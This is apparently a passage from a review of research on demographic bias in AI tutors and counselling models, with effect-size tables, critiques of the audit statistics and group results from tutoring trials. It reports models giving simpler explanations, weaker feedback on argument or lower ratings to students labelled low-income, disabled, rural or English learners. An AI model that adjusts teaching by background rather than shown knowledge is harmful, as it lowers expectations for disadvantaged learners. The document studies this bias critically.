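*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whole student profiles instead of single labels. Indian profiles combined caste, income, disability, gender, location, college, school board and language of instruction. American profiles included race and type of school. The researchers sampled 100 of roughly 5,000 possible profiles for each country and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, with problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

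The next table shows the main differences as effect sizes (the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation). A positive number means the first group got harder explanations.

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| High and low income | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| More and less prestigious college | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Not disabled and disabled | Up to 0.38, but negative in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Urban and rural | 0.10 to 0.32 |
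| Taught in English and in Hindi or a regional language (India) | 0.14 to 0.26 |

Income affected the output of all four models in both countries, but caste and race had no significant effect in most tests. In GPT-4o-mini's explanations for American students, the effect size of 0.30 for income corresponded to grade levels of 11.2 and 10.6, and the effect size of 0.38 for disability to 11.3 and 10.6.

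Gupta and colleagues call language of instruction the largest single effect in India, but its effect sizes are smaller than those for income. They also report that at the Indian Institutes of Technology, students taught in Hindi or a regional language got explanations about 2.6 grade levels simpler. If explanations varied as much as GPT-4o-mini's, with a standard deviation of about 2 grade levels, an effect size of 0.26 would mean a gap of only about half a level. The 2.6-level gap may therefore describe a few extreme profiles.

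In one example, Qwen explained an electrical circuit at grade level 18.7 to a privileged student and at 8.4 to a disadvantaged one. The simpler explanation used most of its permitted length on basic definitions, so it covered less of the solution. Both explanations got the voltage across the capacitor wrong by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200. The correct value is about 173 volts. Readability formulas cannot detect such errors, so a higher grade level does not mean a better explanation.

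### Whether disadvantages compound

The gap in explanation level between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues treat this as evidence that disadvantages compound, because no single trait produced so large a gap. But the combined gap would be larger than each single gap even if the effects only added up. If low income lowered the level by 0.5 and disability lowered it by 0.7, a student with both would get explanations 1.2 levels simpler without any compounding.

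A better test is whether one trait has a larger effect when another is present. Gupta and colleagues report the effect of disability separately for four official caste categories. It lowered the level by 1.06 for Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for the General category, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes. These effects are unequal, as compounding would produce, but they don't rise steadily with disadvantage. The reduction for Scheduled Castes, a historically disadvantaged group, was smaller than for the General category. Each of the eight combinations of caste and disability had only about 12 of the 100 profiles, so some of the variation may come from other traits in those profiles. The results are a good reason to test combinations, but they don't show that every added disadvantage makes the others worse.

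### Newer models and whole conversations

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on decisions a school counsellor makes, such as which students to recommend for advanced courses. The models gave 243,000 answers on four-point scales. When a label was the only information they had about a student, they rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher.

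The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 showed a significant overall difference for only one of 14 labels, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between social classes. Developers have since released newer models, and the variation among those tested suggests that a school can't assume its own model will behave like any of them.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) audited five tutors in complete conversations. Each tutor taught the same simulated student, and only the tutor's instructions mentioned the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. An AI judge scored every message for recognising mistakes, withholding the answer, guiding the student through steps, giving a clear next step and correcting gently.

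For each question, the researchers subtracted the score under one label from the score under another. They ranked the differences by size, then added the ranks of the positive ones to get W⁺ and of the negative ones to get W⁻. The measure of bias is

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻).

Differences of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 rank 3, 1 and 2 by absolute size, so r = (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A value of zero means neither label had a consistent advantage.

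Zhao and colleagues then averaged the absolute value of r over the teaching measures and treated 0.10 as large enough to matter. The largest averages were in physics, at 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, both from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Because they ignore the sign of r, these averages don't show which group got the better teaching. They would also be above zero by chance alone. If a label made no difference and 100 pairs of conversations had unequal scores, the absolute value of r would still average about 0.09.

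Removing labels from a tutor's instructions may not prevent unequal treatment. Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the 0.10 threshold in only one of 12 tests with explicit labels, but reached 0.21 in one test where the instructions gave only the student's name. The researchers used only four names, so the result may depend on those names as well as on the groups they suggest.

### Adaptation or lowered expectations

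Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English may help students with limited English, and they don't claim to know which level would teach best. They object to the models inferring a student's ability from a description of the student's background.

The distinction can be stated precisely. Write k for what the learner has shown they know and b for their background. A tutor that adapts only to knowledge satisfies

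P(reply | k, b) = P(reply | k),

which means that once the tutor has evidence of what the learner can do, background doesn't change the probability of any reply. This rule needs exceptions for practical needs, such as a description of a diagram for a blind pupil.

A quality score based on the reply alone can't test this condition. In the fractions example, a judge looking for a clear next step would approve both "Write 1/2 in sixths" and "Draw a circle and shade half of it". The first suits a pupil who has used common denominators before, and the second may suit one who has not. Without the pupil's record, the judge can't tell which reply is too easy for the pupil.

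In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) came closer to holding knowledge fixed. They gave four models 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils and asked for feedback on each essay several times, changing only the description of the writer. When the pupil was described as learning English, the feedback concentrated on spelling and grammar. The same essays got more comments on evidence and argument without that label. Labels such as Black, Hispanic, female and learning-disabled brought more praise and less criticism.

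The models had the full essay each time, so the label added little about the quality of the writing. A pupil learning English may well want help with grammar, but that is no reason to leave out comments on a weak argument. The same team counted the words most typical of feedback to English learners, and the label raised the share of those words from 4.9% to 8.7%. The team had chosen the words because they were more common in that feedback, so some increase was certain, and its size is more informative than the fact that it occurred.

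In the counselling audit, evidence about the student usually reduced the effect of background. The average difference from an unlabelled student was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. For labels about social class, the difference fell from 0.31 with no other information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. But even with these facts, DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher than unlabelled ones, so a developer can't assume that adding a student's record will remove the bias.

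The record must also measure knowledge well. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, some of whom had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In the first exercise, this rule raised the share who managed three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. A tutor that treated three correct answers in a row as mastery could therefore overestimate what pupils had learned.

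Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used richer evidence to choose practice problems in the high-school trial described earlier, a Python course in Taipei. Their program estimated each student's starting level, highest reachable level and speed of learning. It updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts at each problem and the quality of the student's conversations with an AI tutor. Students in the program scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than students given problems in a fixed order. The initial estimates also drew on a survey, so an auditor would need to check whether any survey answers were proxies for students' backgrounds.

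Some adaptations to a learner's background improve access without lowering expectations. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor that can speak Spanish and six other languages. Teachers choose the problems, so a pupil can get help in another language and still work on the same mathematics as everyone else. Goblins appeared to reach some English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage.

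### What different groups gained in trials

Explanations matter mainly because of what learners gain from them, and audits with simulated students can't measure that. The few trials that report results by group don't establish whether AI tutoring generally narrows or widens gaps between groups.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports randomised trials of Medly, a tutoring platform, in science courses for the GCSE exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The analysis included 312 pupils in physics, 217 in chemistry and 115 in biology. Pupils who qualified for the Pupil Premium, extra funding for disadvantaged children, gained 0.28 standard deviations from the platform (95% interval −0.04 to 0.59), and other pupils gained 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

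The gap appears to have widened slightly, but the trial was too small to tell. The estimated difference between the two groups' gains was 0.57 marks, with an interval from −2.25 to 3.39. The platform's whole effect was only 2 to 3 marks in each subject, so the gap could have widened or narrowed substantially.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that the gains from access to AI were concentrated among students with mid-level prior attainment. If so, those students moved closer to the highest attainers and further ahead of the lowest. Comparing students above and below the median could miss this pattern.

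Weaker students may need a person to help them use an AI tutor. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) compared AI tutoring alone with AI tutoring plus human support. The average difference on state tests was not significant, but students one standard deviation below the mean gained an extra 0.15 standard deviations with human support. Lower-performing students also used the AI tutor less, and training it to explain better would not help students who rarely open it.

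Dropout can also hide a gap. The Taipei course enrolled 1,047 students, but the main result covers 770, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or were not comparable for other reasons. Dropout did not differ significantly between adaptive and fixed practice, so the comparison is probably fair. But the result doesn't measure how much the course helped the students who left.

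### What causes unequal explanations

A reward averaged over all learners permits unequal treatment because it doesn't depend on who gains. But it isn't obvious whether the averaging causes the differences found in audits, as the invented school shows. There, style P works best for group A and style Q for group B.

If the tutor can't tell the groups apart, rewarding the mean gain selects P for everyone. An audit would find identical explanations, although group A gains 20 points and group B only 5. If the tutor can tell them apart, the same reward selects P for group A and Q for group B. An audit would then find different explanations, but group B would gain 11 points instead of 5. Separate rewards for the two groups would select this same tutor, because each group already gets the style that helps it most.

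If training always found the best policy, then, averaging rewards across groups would not make a tutor choose worse explanations for a group it could recognise. But real training doesn't always find it. Group B supplies only a fifth of the dialogues, so most updates would improve how the tutor teaches group A, and it might never learn to teach group B well. A pooled reward could plausibly cause harm in this way, but the audits don't test for it.

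When Weissburg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain exchange rates, it used apples and oranges for a low-income student and mentioned international business to a high-income one. Stereotypes in the training text could easily produce this difference. The prompt may also contribute, because it asked for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but described the student only with a label. Raters' preferences could also have shaped the models before anyone used them as tutors. Comparing commercial models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in training text, raters and rewards all at once.

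A controlled experiment could separate them. Researchers would train two tutors from the same base model, using the same dialogues, simulated learners and stated backgrounds. One tutor's reward would average over all learners. The other tutor's reward would track each group's average gain and give more weight to the group that gained least. The researchers would apply that weight after normalisation, because normalisation would cancel a weight applied earlier. They would repeat each training run several times.

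They would then audit the base model and both tutors with the same questions, records and labels. A gap already present in the base model would point to its earlier training. A gap that grew under the pooled reward but not under the group rewards would point to averaging. A gap that appeared only when the prompt asked for a suitable level would point to the prompt. Made-up labels, such as membership of a fictional club, could help to isolate the effect of stereotypes, because the training text contains no stereotypes about them.

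None of the audits or training experiments discussed here made this comparison. Zhao and colleagues came closest by auditing both TutorRL and its base model. The next table shows the size of r for several measures. Lower values mean more equal treatment.

| Measure | Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle correction, all labels | Physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Withholding the answer, all labels | Chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
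| Recognising mistakes, all labels | Mathematics | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| All five measures, first language only | Mathematics | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| All five measures, first language only | Chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| All five measures, first language only | Physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

Training made treatment more equal on some measures and less equal on others. The increase in inequality between learners with different first languages is the most consistent result, appearing in all three subjects, but it comes from a single trained model. Averaging over groups can't have caused it, because TutorRL learned with only one simulated student. If the increase is real, it is a side effect of the new teaching habits, and a designer could not have found it by looking at the training reward.
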